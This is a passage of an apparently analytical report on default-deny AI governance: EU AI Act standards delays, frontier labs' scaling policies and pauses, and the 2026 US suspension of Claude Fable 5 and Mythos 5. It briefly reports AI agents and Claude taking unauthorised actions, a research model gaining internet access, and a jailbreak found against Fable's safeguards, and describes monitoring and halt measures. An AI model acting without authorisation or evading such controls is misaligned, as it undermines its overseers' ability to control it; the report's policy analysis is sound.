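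The most important comparison is between software renewals and ordinary ones. Critics say a doctor's reassessment prevents harm, while the state says many doctors barely look. Only data on both groups could settle which is true for a given drug. A regulator could then write a checkable rule, such as a list of drugs that require a recent blood test before software may renew them.

Confidentiality rules often limit what the public can learn from a sandbox. Texas protects participants' trade secrets, Utah treats the company's application as a protected record, and in Europe a project's exit report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree. Companies have a fair claim to keep their source code and business plans private, but a much weaker claim to hide test methods and injuries, because the state suspended a public protection to get that information.

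## The EU AI Act: legal duties whose technical standards came late

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, sets broad duties for "high-risk" AI systems and leaves the technical detail to standards that were supposed to be ready before the duties began. The standards were late, and on 27 July 2026, six days before the first group of high-risk systems were due to comply, an amending law postponed the duties. A company in a European sandbox therefore gets help with duties that exist in law but have no agreed technical tests.

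### Broad duties and a technical manual

The Act covers two kinds of high-risk AI systems. The first is stand-alone systems, including software that helps employers, lenders, schools or the police make decisions about people. The second is AI in products, such as a safety component of a medical device or a toy. The provider of either kind, usually the developer, must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and make the system accurate, robust and secure. The provider must also have a quality management system, which is a set of documented procedures for meeting these duties.

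The Act's text alone makes it hard to tell whether a provider has done enough. Article 9, for example, requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable". Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023), in a guide to the standards process, suggest that a standard could settle who must find the risk acceptable, how to estimate it, and which hazards a competent provider should already know about. They doubt that it could set a numerical limit on risk. Food-safety experts can limit the lead in a food to so many parts per million because they have decades of experience with it, but high-risk AI covers too many kinds of product, most of them too new for anyone to have that experience.

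CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations independent of the EU's institutions, are responsible for writing the standards. National standards bodies send experts to the two organisations' joint committee, JTC 21, comment on each complete draft in a public enquiry, and normally vote on the final text. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then checks the published standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

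Citation gives a harmonised standard legal effect by creating a presumption of conformity. If a provider shows that its system meets the standard, authorities and courts presume that it also meets the matching requirements of the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this moves the burden of proof to the authorities, who must then show that the system does not comply. The provider still has the same duties but is much less likely to lose a dispute when the evidence is inconclusive.

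### What a provider does without a standard

Providers do not have to follow the standards, so a missing one does not keep most systems off the market. Under the Act's rule on assessment (*Article 43*, in the European Commission's online copy), providers of most stand-alone systems do their own assessments, with no outside body involved. Without a standard, they have to interpret the Act themselves, and an authority may later disagree.

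Biometric systems, such as software that recognises faces at a distance or infers emotions, are an exception. Their providers may assess themselves only if they apply harmonised standards or common specifications, which are substitute rules the Commission can write when standards are late. If neither exists, or the provider applies only part of a standard, a notified body (an outside assessor designated by a national authority) must examine the provider's quality management and technical documents. For systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a public supervisory authority does the assessment instead.

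During the standards gap, this is a small default-deny rule in a system that relies mostly on self-assessment. It is sensible because a second opinion is most useful when there is no agreed test. But it works only if there are enough assessors, and the EU was also late in setting them up. A provider that could find neither a standard nor an assessor would face a ban that nobody had chosen, much as American drone companies did when no certificate fitted their aircraft.

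Some product laws similarly let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it follows harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer must also apply harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements to skip it. Assessors already approved under product laws can generally check the AI too, so a shortage of assessors is less likely for these products than for biometrics.

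### How the standards fell behind

The Commission adopted its request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, and asked for the standards by 30 April 2025. That would have left 15 months before the first duties began on 2 August 2026, and Pouget and colleagues thought providers would need about a year. The expected date then kept changing. The first four rows below come from Pouget and colleagues, and the last from Longterm Wiki's summary of an announcement by the standards organisations.

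| When | Expected delivery |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | 30 April 2025 |
| August 2024 | End of 2025 |
| April 2025 | Partly in 2026 |
| May 2025 | Mostly just after 2 August 2026, covering only some of the requirements |
| October 2025 | Last quarter of 2026 |

Missing the April 2025 date had no automatic consequences. The Commission updated its request to match the final Act and set a new date of 31 August 2025, which the committee also missed.

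Smith, who writes about AI standards, attributes the delay to the novelty of the task and to the need for consensus in a large, diverse committee. The Commission was asking for standards in areas with no established good practice. The experts volunteer without pay from CEN or CENELEC, and national bodies sometimes ask them for opposite changes to the same draft. They could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard for managing AI, because its goals and definitions differ from the Act's.

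European standards for medical devices and radio equipment had also been late, although engineers had much more experience with those products than with AI. The legislators who set the August 2026 date could have expected similar delays.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC announced an "exceptional package" of measures to speed up the standards (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). According to *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which takes part in the committee's work, small groups of already active experts would finish the drafts, and a draft that won its enquiry vote could skip the final vote. The two organisations had already put unrelated new AI projects on hold.

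These measures save time partly by giving outsiders fewer chances to object. Critics already thought that large technology companies had too much influence on a committee whose experts may not disclose their discussions. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, took its concerns to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced the response on 27 November. Openness matters more for these standards than for a standard on plugs, because the experts may be deciding how much risk to a job applicant's rights is acceptable.

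### A floating start date or a fixed one

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to make the start date of the duties depend on the standards. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, explains that the duties would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other tools for compliance were available. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, chose fixed dates instead. They approved the final text in June 2026, and it became *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026).

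| | Original start | Commission's proposal | Adopted start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 | Six months after confirmation, and no later than 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after confirmation, and no later than 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

The adopted dates are the latest the Commission had proposed, so the floating date could only have made the duties start earlier. If the Commission had confirmed the tools on 1 January 2027, the duties for stand-alone systems would have begun on 1 July, five months earlier than they now will. Confirmation after 2 June 2027 would not have changed when those duties begin.

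However, a floating date rewards delay. Many of the people who write the standards work for companies that will have to follow them, and each month they spent on a draft could have postponed their employers' duties by a month. Even without bad faith, a volunteer with a full-time job would have had less reason to hurry. The proposal limited this problem, because the duties would have started eventually anyway and the Commission could have relied on other tools if the committee was slow.

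If the compliance date is fixed, late standards hurt companies, which have to comply without the presumption of conformity. Biometric providers also have to find an outside assessor. Companies therefore have a good reason to finish the standards, provided they believe the date will hold. But the original date of 2 August 2026 was also fixed, and the standards were not finished in time, so some companies may prefer to lobby for another extension.

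The fixed date is still the better choice, because it does not let the committee that writes the standards decide when the duties begin. It would be more credible if the Commission had common specifications ready in case the committee is late again. The duties could then start with an official text to follow, and nobody could cite missing standards as a reason for more delay. The regulation says only that the Commission should ensure supporting measures are in place "in due time".

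### The arguments over delay

Industry groups mainly argued that companies could not prepare to meet standards that had not been written. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, wanted the duties delayed until standards and official guidance were available. Two telecommunications groups, Connect Europe and GSMA, asked for a year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, whose members include large technology companies, proposed the fixed dates that the legislators later adopted.

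The original timetable had failed. By 2 August 2026, the Official Journal had cited no harmonised standards for the Act. Under that timetable, a small company without specialist lawyers would have had to guess what an authority would accept, and might have had to redo the work once the standards appeared. The Commission estimated that changing the timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million.

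The European consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay, and other non-governmental organisations disputed the need for it. They had a reasonable case, because the text of the duties had been public since July 2024 and a provider does not need a European standard to keep logs or test hiring software for bias. The Commission carried out no separate impact assessment, saying that its amendments were "technical in nature". That description hardly fits a 16-month postponement of the Act's main duties for stand-alone systems. An impact assessment would have been the natural place to compare the savings with the harm the duties might have prevented.

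The legislators could have postponed only the duties that most needed a standard, or started all of them on time without fining providers who tried in good faith to comply. The EU already offers that protection to companies in its regulatory sandboxes. Either option would have addressed much of industry's objection while still getting providers to start working on compliance.

Europe's data-protection authorities supported the general aim of the amendments. According to Niestadt, their joint opinion objected to several other parts:

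- The Commission wanted to end the registration of systems in sensitive areas whose providers had decided that they were not high-risk.
- It wanted to drop companies' duty to make sure that their staff understand AI.
- It wanted to let more companies process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias.

Cooley reports that the legislators kept a simplified form of registration and restored a strict limit on the use of sensitive data. They weakened the staff-training duty but did not remove it. Registration was probably the most important of the three, because a provider that judges its own system to be low-risk avoids the main duties, and without a register the authorities might never learn of that decision. The FDA has this problem with medical software whose makers decide for themselves that it needs no review.

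### The law in the meantime

Until December 2027, new stand-alone systems are permitted by default, subject to general law. A company can sell a program that ranks job applicants without doing the risk management or bias checks that the Act will later require. The rule on outside assessment of biometric systems has no practical effect yet either, because the amendment also postponed the provisions that define which systems are high-risk.

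Companies still have to follow data-protection law, and a medical device that contains AI still has to meet the rules for medical devices. Several parts of the AI Act also apply already:

- The Act has banned certain harmful uses of AI since February 2025. Since 2 December 2026 it has also banned systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, including general systems without adequate safeguards against this.
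- Since 2 August 2026, providers of new chatbots have had to make sure that users know they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes have needed a label.
- Providers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, which the amendment did not postpone.

These rules cover specific abuses and disclosure, but none requires anyone to check whether hiring software rejects good candidates because of their age or sex. Logging is among the postponed duties, so the extra 16 months of use will produce less evidence about such failures than it could have.

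Many systems that enter the market before the start date will escape the high-risk duties for much longer, because the duties apply to them only if their design changes significantly after that date. Under the amendment, one unit on the market before the start date is enough to extend this treatment to every unit of the same type and model. If a company lawfully sells its first copy of a hiring program on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling identical copies for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. A competitor that launches the same program two days later must meet them all. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

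Some exemption for existing systems is reasonable, because it would be unfair to make companies rebuild every product overnight. But an exemption with no end date gives companies a reason to launch before they are ready and to avoid improving a product afterwards. When Congress raised the standard for drugs in 1962, it ordered a review of the ones already on sale. The AI Act requires no such review for systems that private companies use. The damage may be limited, because companies that sell AI software usually want to update it, and a major redesign ends the exemption. The programs most likely to keep the exemption are old ones that nobody is improving, and they are not the ones that most need it.

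### Where the standards stand at the end of 2026

One standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has legal effect. It appeared in July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard in support of the Act. The Commission's citation of it took effect on 14 October, according to the policy database Digital Policy Alert. That was about ten weeks after the duties would originally have started.

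The Commission had asked for standards in ten areas. In July, the standards on risk management, data quality, bias, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity were still drafts, according to Luxembourg's standards body in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). Those are closer to what a customer or job applicant would want checked.

The consumer group ANEC, which helped write EN 18286, says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that the standard turns legal duties into company procedures that an auditor can verify. Good procedures make a good product more likely but do not guarantee one, and the FDA's Pre-Cert pilot had the same weakness. The standard probably does not let biometric providers assess themselves, because it covers the provider's duty to manage quality, while the rule on outside assessment refers to the technical requirements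 for the system.

The timetable is tight again. EN 18286 took about a year to go from public enquiry to citation. If another draft entered public enquiry in December 2026 and moved at the same speed, the Commission would cite it just as the duties for stand-alone systems began, leaving providers almost no time to use it. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in late November civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement of the Act.

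## AI developers' own promises to hold a model back until safeguards are defined

The closest thing to default-deny for frontier models has been a rule that some developers set for themselves. In September 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, voluntarily promised to stop training or releasing more capable models whenever its safeguards were not ready. It has since dropped most of that promise. Both Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless held models back in 2026, mostly for reasons outside their written policies.

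### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) made the promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy is loosely based on biosafety levels, under which laboratories take stricter precautions with more dangerous germs. It covers only catastrophes that a model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| AI Safety Level (ASL) | What the model can do | What Anthropic had to do |
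|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that risks a catastrophe, like a chess program | Nothing |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliably to be useful | Test for signs of ASL-3 and protect the model from opportunistic thieves |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or can act alone at a low level | Before training, secure the model against criminal and terrorist groups; before release, have experts try to misuse it and fail |
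| ASL-4 | Not yet defined | Define it before training any ASL-3 model |

ASL-4 had not been defined, and Anthropic made itself responsible for closing this standards gap in time. If it could not keep up, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

The policy also scheduled tests by effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. Anthropic aimed to set its warning tests to trigger when a model had a sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the dangerous level, and to repeat them after every fourfold increase. A model that narrowly avoided triggering one test would therefore be at most four times past the warning point at the next, and its effective compute would still have to grow by a factor of at least 1.5 to reach the dangerous level. If a model triggered a test and the safeguards were not ready,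 Anthropic would stop training. It could resume once it had defined the next level and secured the model, or if it decided that the test had been too cautious and wrote a new one.

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called its commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of its policy. The company argued that the threat of a pause would motivate it to solve safety problems, because solving them would allow further training. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. But its own board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's decisions.

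### How the promise changed

The first revision, in October 2024, removed the fixed tests and the sixfold margin. Anthropic had found that it could not predict capabilities well enough to establish the margin, and that testing every three months led to rushed work, so it extended the interval to six months. It also disclosed some lapses from the first year, including tests that finished three days late and some that had not used basic methods for getting a model's best performance. None of these lapses seems serious, but omitting those methods matters more than finishing late, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe.

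In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level in advance, saying that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups. In May it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Eight days later it activated ASL-3 protections for the first time, for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic justified the exclusion by saying it thought the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the model's safeguards, not from a few employees stealing the model. That reason is plausible, but Anthropic relaxed the requirement so soon before it had to meet it that it can hardly expect outsiders to take the reason on trust.

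The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* retained the central promise despite these changes. The company could deploy or store a model that had crossed a capability threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place.

Anthropic (2026) replaced that rule in February, when it released version 3.0. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues, in that version and again in the July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. It says that if careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research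 on the most capable models.

This is a real problem, but it was just as foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The company also concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the commitment before competition had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the British research centre GovAI praises the new version for being honest about what one company can do, but worries that it relies on self-reporting and may give other developers an excuse to weaken their own policies.

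### What remains of the promise to pause

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both of which concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
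- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Nor does either apply when Anthropic cannot find out how careful its competitors are. Under the 2023 version, a missing safeguard was enough to stop the work. Now Anthropic must also have favourable evidence about its competitors before it is bound to stop, so the rule is default-permit when it is uncertain about them. The company says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases, but that is a statement of intent.

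The threshold is hard to apply. One way to cross it is for AI to help double the pace of progress, which Anthropic defines as two years' normal progress in one. If computing power and better methods normally produce a ninefold improvement each year, doubling the pace means an 81-fold improvement. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. In this example, that would mean a 76-fold improvement. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell a 76-fold improvement from an 81-fold one, so whether the threshold has been crossed is a matter of judgement.

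Anthropic said on 10 November, in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing, that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed the threshold. Under the policy, the response to the threshold is security research, comprehensive logging of AI development, tests of the models' alignment, and outside review. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Under the 2023 rules, reaching a threshold without the matching safeguards would have stopped training.

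### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's rules

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is closer to the original Anthropic promise. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, while one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI had not yet defined the safeguards for Critical models, and the framework applied a default-deny rule by requiring it to halt further development of any such model until it had.

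OpenAI also allowed itself to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk. In August 2026 the company announced that it would rewrite its safety rules, and by November it had started to use safety cases.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also relies on safety cases. Once a model reaches a critical capability level, the company reviews its safety case before releasing the model and, for some research capabilities, before using it widely in-house. The framework is less definite about stopping training. It warns that one company's precautions protect society only if others adopt similar ones.

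All three companies therefore make some allowance for careless competitors. OpenAI's exception is the easiest to check because it depends on what a competitor has publicly released. Anthropic's conditions depend on what its competitors are about to develop and how well they protect it, and competitors have reasons to keep both secret.

### Mythos Preview: released to selected defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said it would not release to the public. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. More than 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched, so an attacker with the same model could have found and used them.

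Anthropic instead gave access to organisations that could fix the software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. About 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use of the model.

This was conditional entry, and the 2023 policy had allowed for it in a clause on "tiered access" for vetted users. But the version in force in April 2026 did not require it, because that version had thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Anthropic therefore made its most prominent decision to withhold a model outside the policy it had written for such decisions, and could have reversed it without breaking any promise.

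The main objection to restricted access is that it concentrates power. Anthropic, a private company, decided who would learn about flaws in widely used software. Several of the companies it chose, including Amazon and Google, are also its investors. A hospital or a small software firm outside the programme had to wait for others to fix its systems. In a financial sandbox, a regulator picks the participants under published criteria, whereas here Anthropic picked them itself. Anthropic could also keep using the model, so the restriction limited its customers' access but not its own.

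Still, Anthropic had good reasons to start with these firms. They maintain software that billions of people use, so their patches protect many people who never had access to the model. Giving more people access also makes a leak more likely. Two weeks after the announcement, Bloomberg reported that a few unauthorised people had gained access to the model through one of Anthropic's contractors. A head start for defenders is easiest to justify when it is short and has published criteria for who can join and when it ends. A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI offered a model for defensive security work more broadly, to people who verified their identity, and planned to admit thousands.

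By November Anthropic had split access between two products built on the same underlying model. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. This is fairer than a closed list of partners, though Anthropic still decides who qualifies for Mythos.

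### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's pauses concerned training, when a model could do harm before its release. In August 2026, after several incidents in which its AI agents had acted without authorisation, the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Fortune (2026) describes new tools meant to alert OpenAI's safety and security staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and to pause the model automatically if staff cannot resolve the alert in that time.

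In a second, broader pause from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release.

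These measures address the failure that led to the pause, and an outsider with access could test most of them. A 35-second limit is much closer to a safety standard than a promise to be careful is. But the second pause began less than three weeks after the first ended, so the August measures had not been enough. OpenAI also decided for itself when to end each pause.

Anthropic paused some training that summer too, after Claude had taken unauthorised actions during tests. It moved staff to security work, and each team had to meet "security exit criteria" before returning to its usual job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Such criteria are a better way to end a pause than a set date because they tie the restart to finished work, though it would be better still if they were public.

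On 30 November Anthropic announced that it was delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to make the model harder to steal and improve its alignment. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). No incident prompted the delay. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he still considers a complete halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants to go slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that the company is moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security, on top of dozens who had already moved.

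### Who can check or enforce the promises

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the precautions are adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on competitors' models being dangerous anyway. This extra check is sensible because a company can use that excuse at almost any time.

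Outsiders can now see more than they could in 2023. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on an unredacted version of the report and other private data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold for automated research. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. A week before that date, Anthropic had revised the threshold so that it would not count as crossed if AI was speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing. Anthropic said it wanted to detect runaway acceleration, which is reasonable, but it had again changed a test of its own models.

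Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, though METR could say when Anthropic had done so. Zinner notes that the redactions covered forecasts for future models, and Anthropic based its November decision about the threshold on such expectations. The public therefore cannot check that decision. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's. They could reveal a broken promise but could not make the company keep it.

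The law gives these promises some force. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. But a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. California can therefore fine Anthropic for breaking its current policy, but not for replacing the stricter one. American securities law also lets investors sue over false statements in a prospectus. This makes the filing of 10 November more credible than a blog post, but does not oblige the company to pause. Only a government could force an unwilling developer to pause, as the United States did in June 2026 when it ordered restrictions on two of Anthropic's models.

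### What competition does to a promise

Anthropic acknowledged in June that pausing alone would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. It wanted several leading developers to agree on what would start and end a pause and who would supervise it.

The November delay lasted six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic's shares closed almost 16 percent higher that day, which suggests investors did not mind. But rumours of a breakthrough in breaking encryption were circulating at the time, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay.

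Critics think the harm Anthropic does by staying at the front of the AI race outweighs the good its precautions do. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have signed a statement about the risks the company is taking. Amodei replies that a leading company can pull others towards better practices because they compete for the same staff and customers, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. There is some evidence for both views. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks after Anthropic did, but all three companies now leave themselves room to relax their commitments if competitors are careless, and companies can imitate one another in weakening safeguards too.

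In a June 2026 governance report, OpenAI said that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must determine the rules, and that no single lab should decide the pace of AI (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Leaving the rules to governments keeps careful companies from falling behind, since a law would bind their competitors too. But it offers no protection until governments act, and OpenAI itself did not wait for them when it paused training in August.

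Amodei wants a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic's latest commitment is to try a shorter wait of 14 days in the absence of such a law.

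## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that ruled out licensing for such models. The government lifted its restrictions after 18 days without publishing its evidence or the test that the models had to pass.

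### A voluntary review

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, less than two weeks after postponing a similar one, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems, and a voluntary framework for sharing models with the government. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before passing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together.

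The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, although press reports often describe them as a review before public release. It does not specify how much longer the public should wait, or what happens if the reviewers find something alarming. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". But it leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department soon used one of them.

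The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to join, the definition of a covered model is narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that developers may not know in advance whether a classified threshold covers their model. It also expects that a voluntary scheme will become hard for companies to refuse once most of the industry joins.

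### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to the vetted partners in Project Glasswing. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that less than three months earlier the company had thought no safeguards were sufficient for a model of this class.

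Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had already spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable's safeguards, and that none had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites multiple sources who said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for the new order.

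Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Officials telephoned Anthropic on Friday 12 June. A source close to the company told Fox Business that in the first call officials only asked it to take Fable down within 90 minutes, without giving details. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, and Anthropic shut off both models for every customer.

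### How a letter worked as a ban

Export law lets the Commerce Department require a licence to send sensitive goods or technology abroad. The department usually imposes this requirement through public rules, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular transaction now needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has used these letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China.

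The June letter covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, because export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's country. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it could comply only by shutting out Americans too. People had been able to use Fable unless somebody stopped them, but after the letter the models would stay off until the department acted.

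It is doubtful that the department had this power. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill pending in Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have it. It is also strange that the letter cut off Canadians under a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

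The department's best argument is probably that access could leak the technology itself through distillation, in which outsiders put huge numbers of questions to a model and use the answers to train their own. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the same rules let a company give foreigners in the United States a compiled program even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. The department lifted the controls a week later, which gave a court much less reason to decide the question.

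S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that these letters do not need the interagency review that licence applications normally get. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy conduct that review, so stopping a model requires approval from fewer agencies than licensing its return.

### What Anthropic agreed to

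On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted selected users of Mythos 5 from the licence requirement. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that they included more than 100 American institutions. Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the model with fewer safeguards returned first, presumably because the government could choose who used it. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of exempt users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

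Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, quotes Lutnick's account of the terms. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these models and future ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists four more specific commitments:

- For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give the government early access to both the model and its safeguards.
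- It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and share its fixes for testing.
- It will supply staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will help develop a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

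Nobody outside the talks knows whether the government required 99 percent, or any specific figure. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick what criteria would govern the models' return, who would decide, and whether the department had judged other companies' models by the same standard. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), requested answers by 26 June. On that date Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards are in place" but did not explain what made them appropriate.

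Even with a published figure of 99 percent, a safety standard would have to define whether the figure counts attempts, attackers or useful answers. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through is too vague to help an attacker, and its monitoring might catch someone who keeps trying.

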